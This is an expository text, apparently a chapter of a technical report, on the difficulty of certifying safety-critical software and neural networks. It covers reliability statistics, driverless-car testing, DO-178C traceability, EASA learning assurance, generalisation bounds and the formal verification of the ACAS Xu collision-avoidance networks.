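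Hardware engineers calculate very low failure rates by multiplying those of separate units, assuming the units fail independently. Some software engineers proposed doing the same by having several teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail on one input in a million and run once a second. The system has about one chance in 100 million of failing in an hour if the versions fail independently, but the chance could be as high as one in 100 if they don't.

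Experiments suggest that separately written programs do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so a program by another team is more likely to fail on it too. A test that finds no joint failures proves little, because joint failures that occur once in 10 million hours would most likely not appear in a century of testing.

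According to Littlewood and Strigini, a reasonable observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failure should put its chance of surviving another *t* hours at *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer can be 95 percent sure only that the program will survive about the next 53. The odds are even that it will run for as long again as it already has, so even odds of surviving another billion hours require a billion hours of observation without failure.

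Software this reliable may still be possible despite these arguments. Littlewood and Strigini point to American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. The evidence came from very many copies in service. Establishing such reliability before deployment is difficult, and aviation deployed software without doing so. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, report that the British regulator admitted it could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an airliner that pilots fly through computers.

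### Thirty-six errors an hour

An image-recognition network with an accuracy of 99.9 percent gets one image in a thousand wrong. A camera on a moving vehicle may deliver ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the network would make 36 errors an hour. If every wrong image caused a catastrophe, the aviation limit would allow only one error in 36 trillion images.

An error on one image may not matter if the network gets the next one right. But consecutive images show nearly the same scene, so a network that misses a grey lorry against a grey sky will probably miss it again in the next few images. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the probability of ten errors in a row would be one in 10³⁰ if errors were independent. Because they are not, all 36 errors could, in a bad case, come in a single run of 3.6 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 100 metres.

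Knight and Leveson's experiment compared separately written programs, so it does not measure how often one network repeats its mistakes. But the explanation that some inputs are difficult applies even more strongly here, since the same network is processing almost the same picture. The way networks learn is another reason to expect errors to cluster. Delseny and colleagues attribute part of a network's error to training on only a sample of the inputs it may encounter. Errors will tend to cluster where that sample contained few examples, for instance at dusk or in heavy rain.

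Most errors are probably harmless, since mistaking a distant bush for a signpost, for example, seldom changes how a car drives. Accuracy cannot confirm this, because it counts every error equally, whether the system misidentifies a bush or a lorry. At 36 errors an hour, the system would meet the aviation limit only if fewer than one error in 36 billion were catastrophic. Establishing that share by watching errors occur would still take 3 billion hours of operation.

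The network's errors don't necessarily come in runs, and most may be harmless. The risk depends on how often the network makes the same dangerous mistake for long enough to affect the vehicle, and on how the rest of the system responds. To estimate this risk, testers have to record sequences of images and their consequences, which a score on separate photographs doesn't include.

### Simulation and faster tests

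Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need methods besides driving, such as simulation. Computers can supply the hours, since ten thousand simulators running at ten times real speed would complete 3 billion hours in about three and a half years.

Simulated hours count as evidence about the real world only if the simulator produces dangerous situations as often as they really occur and makes the system's sensors respond as they would in reality. Littlewood and Strigini state the same condition for any statistical test. They note that industrial teams have sometimes met it and later confirmed their predictions in service, but those predictions concerned only modest levels of reliability. To support a limit of one failure in a billion hours, a simulator must correctly represent events so rare that its builders may never have seen one.

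Small doubts about the simulator soon outweigh its results. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simulator leaves out a situation in which the system would fail once in 100,000 hours. That possibility adds one failure per 100 million hours to the expected rate, which is ten times the aviation limit, however many simulated hours the system completes. The same addition would be only about 4 percent of the road death rate with human drivers. Simulation is much better at finding failures than at proving they are rare, because engineers can check a suspected failure on a real vehicle.

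Testers can also work faster without a simulated world if a machine has long idle periods they can skip. Butler and Finelli calculated the average time to see one failure if each test takes a tenth of a second and the requirement is again one failure in a billion ten-hour missions.

| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
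| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |

If a machine rarely has to make a decision, a short test can cover a lifetime of its decisions. But flight controls need at least ten inputs a second, and testers cannot change that rate. Butler and Finelli add that slower systems usually do more work for each input, so each test takes longer than a tenth of a second, and someone also has to check whether each answer was correct.

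Accelerated testing is more useful for machines that act only on demand. By the same 3 / *p* rule, 300 emergency landings in a row without a failure would support a failure probability below one in 100. A reactor protection system with a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands would need 30,000 trials without a failure, which is a lot of work but possible.

Engineers speed up tests of mechanical parts by overloading them. A bracket that survives twice its normal load will probably survive the normal one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, software has no equivalent test because it tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under measurable strain. Car developers can still find more faults per mile by concentrating on difficult situations, such as children running out between parked cars. But to turn the results into a failure rate, they must know how often each situation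 occurs on real roads, and the estimate will omit failures in any situation they didn't list.

### Starting from what engineers already know

Engineers usually have evidence besides tests, such as the system's design, the performance of similar products and sometimes a mathematical proof about part of the system. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. It starts with a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises it as results come in. Few engineers could justify a complete prior belief, however. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only what they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior belief consistent with that statement.

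Suppose that an assessor is 90 percent confident, before any test, that a machine's failure rate is no more than a tenth of the limit *p*. The least favourable belief puts that 90 percent at exactly a tenth of *p* and the remaining 10 percent just above *p*. To become 95 percent confident that the machine meets the limit, the assessor then needs a test without failures of length

*n* = ln(19/9) / 0.9*p* ≈ 0.83 / *p*

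This is a little over a quarter of the usual 3 / *p*. For road deaths, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to about 76 million, which could save a large fleet a lot of time. For one failure per billion flight hours, it falls from 3 billion hours to 830 million, or about 95,000 years.

At the aviation limit, nearly all of this assessor's confidence comes from the starting belief. A million hours without failure would raise it from 90 percent to 90.01 percent. Littlewood and Strigini found the same with a different prior. An observer who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000, must essentially believe in those odds before testing starts.

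The 90 percent therefore needs its own support. If the same development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, with no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Eight successes would justify 90 percent. But each success means that an earlier product met the limit, which only very long service could have shown. The new product must also closely resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

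Good design can let assessors draw stronger conclusions from limited evidence. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a system's structure can lead to a simple formula for the confidence an assessor may have in it. In one design, a complex channel is backed up by a channel so simple that it may have no faults at all. The chance that both fail on a demand is then no more than the complex channel's failure probability multiplied by the chance that the simple one has any fault. If tests put the first figure at one in 10,000 and analysis puts the second at one in 100, the result is one in a million. This calculation does not assume that two faulty programs fail at different times. The method requires a safe action that a very simple channel can carry out, such as shutting down a reactor. An aircraft about to land may have no such option.

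### Fleets, updates and new cities

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their RAND report, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in automatic mode over six years. Part of the report's pessimism is now out of date. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has driven 271.3 million driverless miles, more than the 161 million needed to detect a 20 percent reduction in injuries, and it reports a reduction about four times as large.

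For deaths, Waymo's total is just short of the 275 million miles that would be enough if nobody had died. Even reaching that number would be limited evidence, because the RAND benchmark covers all American roads and vehicles, including freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo's cars drive mostly on city streets. Estimating the cars' own death rate to within 20 percent would still take billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked whether driving could establish safety before companies released the cars to the public, and fleet data come too late to answer that.

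The same record would be far too short to show that an airliner's system is safe enough. At 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even with no failures in that time, the record would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 3.6 million hours, a rate about 280 times the aviation limit.

Adding up miles also assumes that the system and its surroundings stayed the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) calls the RAND calculation dated for this reason. He writes that every software update and every change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience.

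Under the strictest view, each update resets the count of miles to zero. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and updates its software weekly would then drive just enough with each version to pass the zero-failure test for injuries, but never nearly enough to pass the one for deaths. Most updates change only a small part of the software, so resetting the count discards useful evidence. But counting every old mile in full overstates the evidence, because a changed line can affect parts of the program that nobody edited.

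A small chance that an update did harm matters more when the failure limit is stricter. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an update made fatal car crashes ten times as frequent, and otherwise it did no harm. The expected death rate rises by only 9 percent, and the operator of a large fleet would probably notice a tenfold increase fairly soon. Now suppose a flight system met its limit of one failure per billion hours before an update, and there is a 1 percent chance that the update raised the rate to one per million. The expected rate becomes 11 times the limit, and the fleet could fly for years before anyone noticed.

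Moving a car to a new city changes the mix of situations it encounters, even if its software stays the same. A car that fails 100 times as often on icy roads as on dry ones will fail more than five times as often overall if it moves from a city where ice accounts for 0.1 percent of driving to one where it accounts for 5 percent. The company could predict this increase if it knew how the car performs on ice, but it may have too little data from icy roads to know. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

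Companies can limit the damage by changing a proven system in small steps and running each new version on part of the fleet before the rest receives it. Kalra and Paddock recommend that regulators take a similar approach, using pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as evidence accumulates. Gradual change is workable for cars because injuries are frequent enough to show within weeks or months that a version is much worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that it does not work indefinitely, because in some large programs repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

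### What testing can establish for cars and airliners

A company with a large fleet can show that a particular version of its driverless car injures people less often than human drivers do on the same streets. It can also show that the car kills people less often, if the improvement is large and the fleet drives hundreds of millions of miles without major changes to the car. Before release, a company with a test fleet of ordinary size can show only that the car doesn't cause injuries and minor crashes much more often than human drivers do. It therefore has to measure the rate of fatal crashes after release, while the first passengers and pedestrians are exposed to the risk.

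For airliners, testing can show that a system is too dangerous but cannot show that it is safe enough. If ten test aircraft each flew 5,000 hours without a failure, the results would support a failure rate below about one in 17,000 hours. The required rate is about 60,000 times lower, so other evidence would have to cover the gap. General industry has the same problem at its strictest safety level, SIL 4. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at this level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

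Butler and Finelli saw only two options, neither appealing. Engineers could ask less of the software, or they could stop trying to measure its reliability by experiment. Britain's nuclear industry asked less. Its guidelines in the early 1990s never allowed engineers to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate protection as well. Civil aviation gave up on measurement. Its software guidance, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, sets no numerical limit for software errors because no available method of estimating them gave enough confidence. Regulators look instead at how engineers specified, wrote and checked the program, and such evidence is much harder to produce when nobody wrote down what the program should do.

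## Understanding a system whose behaviour was learned

The main guidance for aviation software is DO-178C, which industry committees completed in 2011. Engineers who follow it must be able to justify every part of a program. Nobody can do that for the numerical settings, or weights, of a neural network. Engineers and regulators have therefore been developing other evidence from the data, the training process and the conditions of use.

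### From a requirement to a test

Suppose engineers write a requirement that an aircraft's software shall apply the brakes after landing if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and either the pilot has armed automatic braking or an emergency landing is in progress. A programmer turns this into a line of code with three conditions, and testers write tests from the requirement. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* explains that, under DO-178C, engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and their results.

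Reviewers can follow these links from the requirements to the code to find requirements that nobody implemented, and from the code back to the requirements to find functions that nobody asked for. NASA's software handbook recommends two-way tracing for both reasons. If the programmer had added a maintenance mode that also applies the brakes, reviewers would find no requirement for it. They would either delete it or write a requirement and assess the danger of the mode switching on during take-off.

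*Structural coverage* measures which parts of the code the tests have exercised. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), it is meant to show that the tests based on requirements are adequate or to help engineers improve them. Software at level A, the strictest, needs *modified condition/decision coverage*, in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, as four tests do for the brakes.

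| Test | Weight on wheels | Braking armed | Emergency landing | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | On |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Off |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | On |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, and they have different outcomes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for the arming switch, and of tests 3 and 4 for the emergency landing. The method saves a lot of work when a decision has many conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough. An outsider can also check the result. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst gives certification authorities a five-step way to evaluate claims of coverage without a software tool.

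If the testers had forgotten about emergency landings, test 4 would be missing, and the coverage analysis would show that no test had exercised that condition. They could then look up the requirement and write the test. But the requirement itself could still be wrong. If the wheel sensors fail to register the aircraft's weight on a flooded runway, the brakes will stay off even though the requirement, code and tests all match.

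### Why a pedestrian detector breaks the chain

A car's camera system might be required to detect pedestrians up to 50 metres ahead. Delseny and colleagues tried to make the word "pedestrian" precise. Their dictionary defined it as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" includes them, but the dictionary defined that word only as "human", which doesn't help a programmer describe one in terms of pixels. The requirement for the brakes also uses ordinary words, but "weight on wheels" corresponds to a sensor signal that the program can read directly.

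Engineers therefore use labelled images to complete the specification. If those images contain no wheelchair users, the specification has a gap that nobody can find by reading it. The images can also add rules that nobody wanted. Delseny and colleagues mention a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A reviewer could find and delete an unwanted rule in ordinary code, but the network stores the rule about snow in the same weights that it uses to recognise animals.

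Reviewers cannot trace the weights to requirements either. *Formal and Practical Elements*, by engineers at the autonomous flight company Xwing and a Stanford researcher, gives three reasons. A network may have millions of weights, and different groups of them matter for different inputs, so nobody can isolate the effect of a single weight. The weights get their values from examples rather than from physics or a written requirement. People also often cannot interpret the intermediate descriptions of an image that the network's inner layers build.

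Structural coverage is almost meaningless for the detector. Processing nearly any image runs every line of the network's code, so a single test can achieve full coverage. Some researchers instead measure *neuron coverage*, the share of the network's units that a set of tests activates strongly. This reveals units that the tests never activated, but the network's output depends on the combination of many units. A few images might activate every unit at least once, while a thousand units that are each either active or inactive have about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations. Testers also learn little from an inactive unit about what they forgot to test, whereas the untested emergency condition led them to a particular requirement.

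Testers also need to know the right answer for each image. For the brakes, they can work out the answer from the requirement, but for photographs a person usually has to supply it. A simulator records where it places each pedestrian, so it can provide the answers automatically, but engineers then have to show that its images are realistic enough.

### What engineers identified in 2021 and 2025

Delseny and colleagues wrote their white paper as part of DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning. They considered only systems that stop learning before they enter service and identified seven main challenges.

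| Challenge | Question for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | How many dangerous failures per hour will its errors on images cause? |
| Resilience | Can the car stay safe after the detector makes an error? |
| Specifiability | Can engineers state what it should detect? |
| Data quality and representativeness | Do the images reflect the streets where the car will drive? |
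| Explainability | Can people find out why it missed someone? |
| Robustness | Does it cope with unfamiliar images, and do similar images get similar answers? |
| Verifiability | Can tests or proofs show that it meets its requirements? |

Aircraft already rely on modern processors so complex that engineers treat them partly as black boxes, but Delseny and colleagues concluded that the reasons for trusting processors mostly don't apply to learned components. Manufacturers sell the same processor for many uses, so users have years to find its faults, and it accepts only instructions from a precise list. A runway detector has one specialised task, and there is no such list of the images it might receive. Aviation also relies on Kalman filters, which estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements and depend heavily on data. But these filters have few inputs and contain a model of the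 aircraft's motion, and a dedicated standard specifies how to test them. Doing the same for learned components would mean writing a new standard for each function.

In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion. They reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and found no established method of certifying learned software. They attributed the problem to how the software learns its rules, which means a specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

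The National Academies committee, which described the field at the end of 2024, found much the same problems. It calls for components that can estimate their uncertainty about each input, recognise inputs outside their competence and withstand known disturbances. Engineers should also be able to trace an error to particular training data or to conditions outside the intended domain. But the committee emphasises the surrounding system more, because it expects that learned components will never be perfect.

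It also recommends that operators look for new situations and retrain the component to handle them. This would fill gaps in the specification, although each retrained version needs new evidence. Foundation models are very large networks that developers train on enormous data sets and then adapt to particular tasks. The committee says their size has so far made it virtually impossible to explain them or trace their errors.

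### Learning assurance step by step

*Learning assurance* applies the discipline of conventional software development to data and training. Engineers first define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. For a runway detector, these might include the weather, the time of day and the type of runway. *Formal and Practical Elements* also calls for an estimate of how often each condition will occur, because a detector that fails in fog is more dangerous at a foggy airport.

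It is hard to write down a complete ODD in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish the range of each parameter from the relationships between parameters. The possible range of an aircraft's landing speed is fairly easy to state, but how that speed depends on weather and visibility is much harder. Their method therefore derives the ODD from recorded operations. It gives each recorded condition *xᵢ* a bell-shaped function *αᵢ*, which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition *x*, it combines these values as

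*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × …

If a new condition gets values of 0.6 and 0.5 from two recorded landings, and all others are too far away to matter, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the ODD if the result reaches a threshold that engineers set using separate data. The method also narrows any function that gives too high a value to conditions known to be outside the ODD. It can capture relationships that experts would struggle to write down, but it tends to leave out conditions that nobody recorded. It may also include a dangerous gap between recorded points if nobody has marked that gap as outside the ODD.

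Once they have an ODD, engineers can decide how much data they need and how varied it must be. They then collect and label the data, recording details such as the time and place of each image. They also keep a history of additions and corrections. If they add simulated images, *Formal and Practical Elements* recommends checking the simulator against real flights.

How well engineers can show that the data are representative depends on the task. Delseny and colleagues contrast mammograms with video of open streets. Mammograms all show the same part of the body, are taken by a carefully controlled procedure, and differ mainly because of known factors such as age and body size, so researchers can check that each group is present in suitable numbers. Delseny and colleagues consider this approach futile for street video unless engineers severely restrict the ODD. Engineers can still detect some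 images that differ from the training data, but they cannot guarantee beforehand that nothing important is missing.

Labelling may also affect the results. Delseny and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Although they followed the original procedures very carefully, the accuracy of leading classifiers fell by 3 to 15 percent on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 percent on the new ImageNet one. The researchers suspected small differences in how people had labelled the images.

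Engineers divide the labelled data into three independent sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between designs. A separate team keeps the test set from the developers until the end, because a network can score well on images that influenced its design and still do badly on new ones. The sets would not be independent if neighbouring frames from the same flight were split between them.

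Delseny and colleagues disagreed about whether all three sets must be representative. One proposal was to require this only of the test set, since regulators base their judgement on it. A company could then train on whatever data worked best, including an unusually large number of rare situations. But the company might not discover weaknesses in its training data until the end, and regulators would lose one level of checking.

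During training, engineers record everything they need to reproduce the result, including the network's design, initial weights, software versions and source of any random numbers. Some mistakes at this stage are obvious, such as setting all the initial weights to zero. Delseny and colleagues tried to work out how each possible mistake would affect the safety of the whole system, but the training process was too complex and opaque, so they examined the effects on intermediate properties such as robustness instead.

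There is also disagreement about how much of the training process regulators need to see. *Formal and Practical Elements* argues that they need only the finished network and the test data, much as they might test a piece of hardware without following every step of its design. This is reasonable if the test can establish the required reliability, but if it cannot, training records are among the few other kinds of evidence available.

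When the trained network performs well enough, engineers transfer it to the computer that will run it in service. That computer may have too little memory or processing power for the original version, so they often store the weights less precisely. This can change the network's answers, occasionally for the better, so they have to test it again on that computer and measure how long it takes to respond. Existing software and hardware standards cover most of this work.

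### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements for the whole system to the detailed design and code. The right side runs up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system, and each test checks the work at the same height on the left. A single V has no natural place for training, so EASA and the company Daedalean proposed joining two Vs into a W.

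In the first V, engineers go from requirements to data and training, then evaluate the trained network, repeating the cycle until it is good enough. In the second V, they put the network on its target hardware and verify it there. Separating the two helps them locate problems. If the network performs well on a development computer but badly in the aircraft, the fault probably arose during implementation. If it performs badly on the development computer, engineers should look at the data or the training.

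The ODD partly replaces the traceability of ordinary software. Engineers can link a requirement to conditions in the ODD, then to the images that represent those conditions, and then to the test results for those images, even though they cannot link it to particular weights. If a car must detect pedestrians at dusk in the rain, a reviewer can ask how many training and test images show this and how many pedestrians the network missed in them. If there are no such images, the reviewer has found an omission, like the missing emergency test for the brakes.

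However, the number of categories grows quickly with the number of parameters. Six parameters with five ranges each give 15,625 combinations. By the 3 / *p* rule, showing an error rate below one in 100 for each combination would take 300 error-free images, or about 4.7 million in total. Ten parameters would give almost 10 million combinations. Engineers therefore have to merge categories or assume that the network behaves similarly in neighbouring ones. The categories also don't cover everything that matters. For example, an unusual coat might confuse a detector even if the weather, light and distance are all familiar.

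*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) lists what EASA expects from this process. Applicants should give numerical bounds on how well the network will perform on new data, check it against its requirements, and show that it behaves stably throughout the ODD, including in rare cases. Delseny and colleagues point out that these steps can compensate for one another. If engineers could prove mathematically at the end that the network meets every requirement, they could relax some of the earlier steps. Such a proof is not feasible for most vision systems, so more of the evidence has to come from the data and the training.

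EASA published its objectives before it had settled how companies should meet them. Its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists anticipated methods, and the agency planned to complete the list using research, experience from certification projects and new industry standards. The guidance names in particular Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a research project under the European Union's Horizon Europe programme. An applicant can therefore know what it must show but not yet which evidence EASA will accept.

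### What a generalisation bound can guarantee

A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a network may perform on new data than on the data already examined. The simplest kind applies to a finished network and a test set that played no part in its development. If the test set contains *n* independent images, then with 95 percent confidence

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(20) / 2*n*)

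With 10,000 images, the last term is about 0.012. A network that got 0.1 percent of the test images wrong could therefore have a true error rate of up to about 1.3 percent. To reduce the last term to one in 100,000, testers would need about 15 billion images. If the network made no errors, the 3 / *p* rule would require only 300,000 images to support an error rate below one in 100,000.

A bound based on the training data has to account for the network having fitted its weights to those same images. A more flexible network can more easily fit them without performing well on others. Theorists measure this flexibility with the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of examples that a type of model can fit whatever their labels. For *N* training images, the gap between the error rates on training and new images is at most roughly proportional to √(VC / *N*).

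Delseny and colleagues find that a network with a VC dimension of 100,000 needs at least about 10¹⁵ training images to keep the gap to no more than one in 100,000. A camera taking ten images a second would need more than 3 million years to collect them, and even then the images would not be independent. In practice, networks often perform much better than these bounds suggest, because the bounds must hold for every network of the same type and every distribution of data. Researchers have found tighter bounds for some cases, but Delseny and colleagues knew of no practical way to link errors on a data set to errors in operation with the required confidence.

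All these bounds assume that the examined images are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the images the network will receive in service. A bound calculated from images of dry cities would not apply in snow. The ODD and the checks on data are meant to justify this assumption. For very rare dangers, justifying it can be harder than calculating the bound.

The number of misses per hour also depends on where a car drives. Delseny and colleagues imagine a detector that misses one obstacle in a thousand. It would miss about 0.06 obstacles an hour in a city where it meets one a minute, but only 0.001 an hour in the country, where it meets one an hour. If every miss were catastrophic, showing that a detector met the aviation limit would again take 3 billion hours without a miss.

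The evidence is much easier to obtain for less critical functions. An illustrative analysis in *Formal and Practical Elements* allows a landing system to miss the runway on one approach in 10,000, because other equipment limits the consequences. Around 30,000 independent approaches without a miss would support a claim that the system meets that limit. The analysis allows a wrong pitch angle, the angle of the aircraft's nose, on only one approach in a billion, which would take 3 billion approaches to support.

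Delseny and colleagues conclude that a designer must compare a network's expected error rate with the risk the whole system can accept. If the network's errors are much too frequent, careful engineering of the network alone cannot reduce the risk enough, and the system needs independent protection. If the two are similar, engineers must control both the network's statistical errors and ordinary development mistakes. If the network's errors are far rarer than the acceptable risk, ordinary mistakes are the main concern and the existing standards may be enough.

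### Explanations for engineers and for users

Engineers and users need explanations for different purposes. After an accident, an investigator wants to know why the detector missed a pedestrian, how to fix it and which other situations might cause the same failure. A driver who has to take over within seconds needs to know what is happening on the road, what the car cannot handle and what to do next. A detailed account of the network's calculations would only distract the driver. EASA similarly treats explanations for development and investigation as part of technical assurance, and explanations during operation as a matter of human factors.

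Explanations that people can read are not always useful. Delseny and colleagues recall the expert systems of the 1990s, which made decisions by applying written rules. Specialists could inspect every rule, but a single decision might depend on so many that users could not follow it. Restating the rules did not help much, so researchers developed systems that let users ask why or how the program had reached a conclusion.

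A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, so the path it followed through those questions explains the decision. Neural networks usually need a *post-hoc* explanation, which another method produces afterwards, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the answer. Such an explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the network did, but an unfaithful one can still look convincing. A highlighted pedestrian might reassure an engineer even if the network had relied mainly on the zebra crossing underneath.

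The evidence that these explanations are faithful is weak. In 2021 Delseny and colleagues wrote that methods of producing accurate explanations were not fully reliable, and that there was no concrete way to prove an explanation correct. In 2025 the National Academies committee still listed methods of explaining and attributing predictions on a large scale as a research gap. An explanation can nevertheless help an engineer decide what to test. If it suggests that a classifier relies on snow, the engineer can test the classifier on pictures of wolves without snow and huskies with snow. The results are good evidence even if the explanation was unreliable.

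An explanation should also help people make better decisions, which has to be tested separately. A faithful explanation may take too long to read, and a persuasive one may lead people to accept a wrong answer. A good experiment would compare people who see only the system's answer with people who also see an explanation, and include cases where the system is wrong. The MASAI trial cannot show whether highlighting suspicious areas improved radiologists' decisions, because it did not test the highlighting separately from the choice of whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

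*Formal and Practical Elements* argues that certification does not require explanations of a network's inner workings. Designs change too quickly for regulators to study each one, and allowing only interpretable models could exclude better-performing ones. The paper proposes judging the network by its performance across the ODD and keeping explanations for debugging and investigations. The argument is persuasive for the paper's runway detector, because conventional systems check its output and testing can verify the permitted error rate. It is much weaker for systems limited to one failure in a billion hours, a rate that testing cannot verify. Even for less demanding functions, the test data must include cases that would expose a false shortcut, and the National Academies committee expects better explanation methods to help engineers find such cases.

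### Assurance levels in published demonstrations

Published demonstrations have reached development assurance level (DAL) C, two levels below the strictest. The clearest example is a system that recognises signs beside runways and taxiways. Its developers first showed that a version met the objectives for level D. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), they upgraded it to level C by combining learning assurance with a design in which other parts of the system limit the effect of the network's mistakes. Researchers did this work to show that the objectives could be met, which is not the same as an authority approving a product for service.

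The required level depends on how the classifier is used, as its developers' examples show. The classifier can show pilots which signs it has recognised, or it can warn them or apply the brakes if the aircraft is about to pass a holding position without permission. If its output helped to control an autonomous aircraft, it could need level B or A, depending on the type of aircraft, although it would still be recognising the same signs.

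Christensen and colleagues also put the limit at level C in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They write that researchers have shown learned components to be compatible with conventional assurance up to that level in selected applications, but that standard verification methods are insufficient above it. Their own project, on collision avoidance, suggests that the missing specification is a large part of the difficulty. Nobody can list every image that contains a pedestrian, but this project had a table that gives the correct advice for each listed situation. Engineers trained networks to reproduce the table, so a computer could compare every entry with the network's answer. The networks got at least 97 percent right, and the developers stored the correct answers for the exceptions separately.

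## Proving limits and enforcing them with monitors

Engineers who cannot trace a network's weights to requirements can still limit what it does. They can prove mathematically that its output stays within bounds for every input in a stated range, or build a system around the network that corrects or overrides its output. Researchers have tried both approaches on ACAS Xu, a system that steers drones away from other aircraft.

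### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is the drone version of ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision-avoidance system that large airliners must carry. It uses seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It selects one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

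The designers had a computer score every advisory in every situation, rather than writing rules for choosing between them. The scores came from a probabilistic model of encounters and weighed the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. The resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). Thinning it out by a factor of 180 still left 600 million scores, which took up more than 2 gigabytes. The designers wanted something under 120 megabytes that would run on existing aircraft computers, because certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

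Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6 percent of situations. A neural network needed only 2.4 megabytes, but training it to reproduce the scores accurately was not enough, because the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can swap them. Julian and colleagues gave extra weight to errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised the others. For turns, agreement with the table rose from 72–74 percent to 90–94 percent. In simulated encounters, the network outperformed the table on most measures because it smoothed out abrupt jumps between entries.

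To speed up calculation, the designers then replaced the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. A computer can check a table entry by entry, but these networks also give answers for every point between the entries. The designers had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but these could not rule out a bad answer at one of those points.

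### A proof on two hidden units

Most networks that researchers have verified use *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their method on a network with one input *x*, two hidden units and one output *y*:

*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *a* + *b*

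Suppose that *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, and engineers have to show that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation is to calculate a range for each unit in turn. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit, because it allows for *a* and *b* both being 1, which cannot happen.

The engineers can then split the problem into two cases. If *x* is positive or zero, *b* is 0 and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0 and *y* equals −*x*, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the limit of 1.5 holds for all of them, including the infinitely many that nobody could test. If the limit had been 0.8, the search would have found a *counterexample* such as *x* = 0.9, and anyone could confirm it by running the network.

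Splitting a unit doubles the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 units could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as networks grow. Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the splits. To look for a violation, it starts with values that may break the rules of some units and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit only after five repairs have failed to settle it. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often determined all the others.

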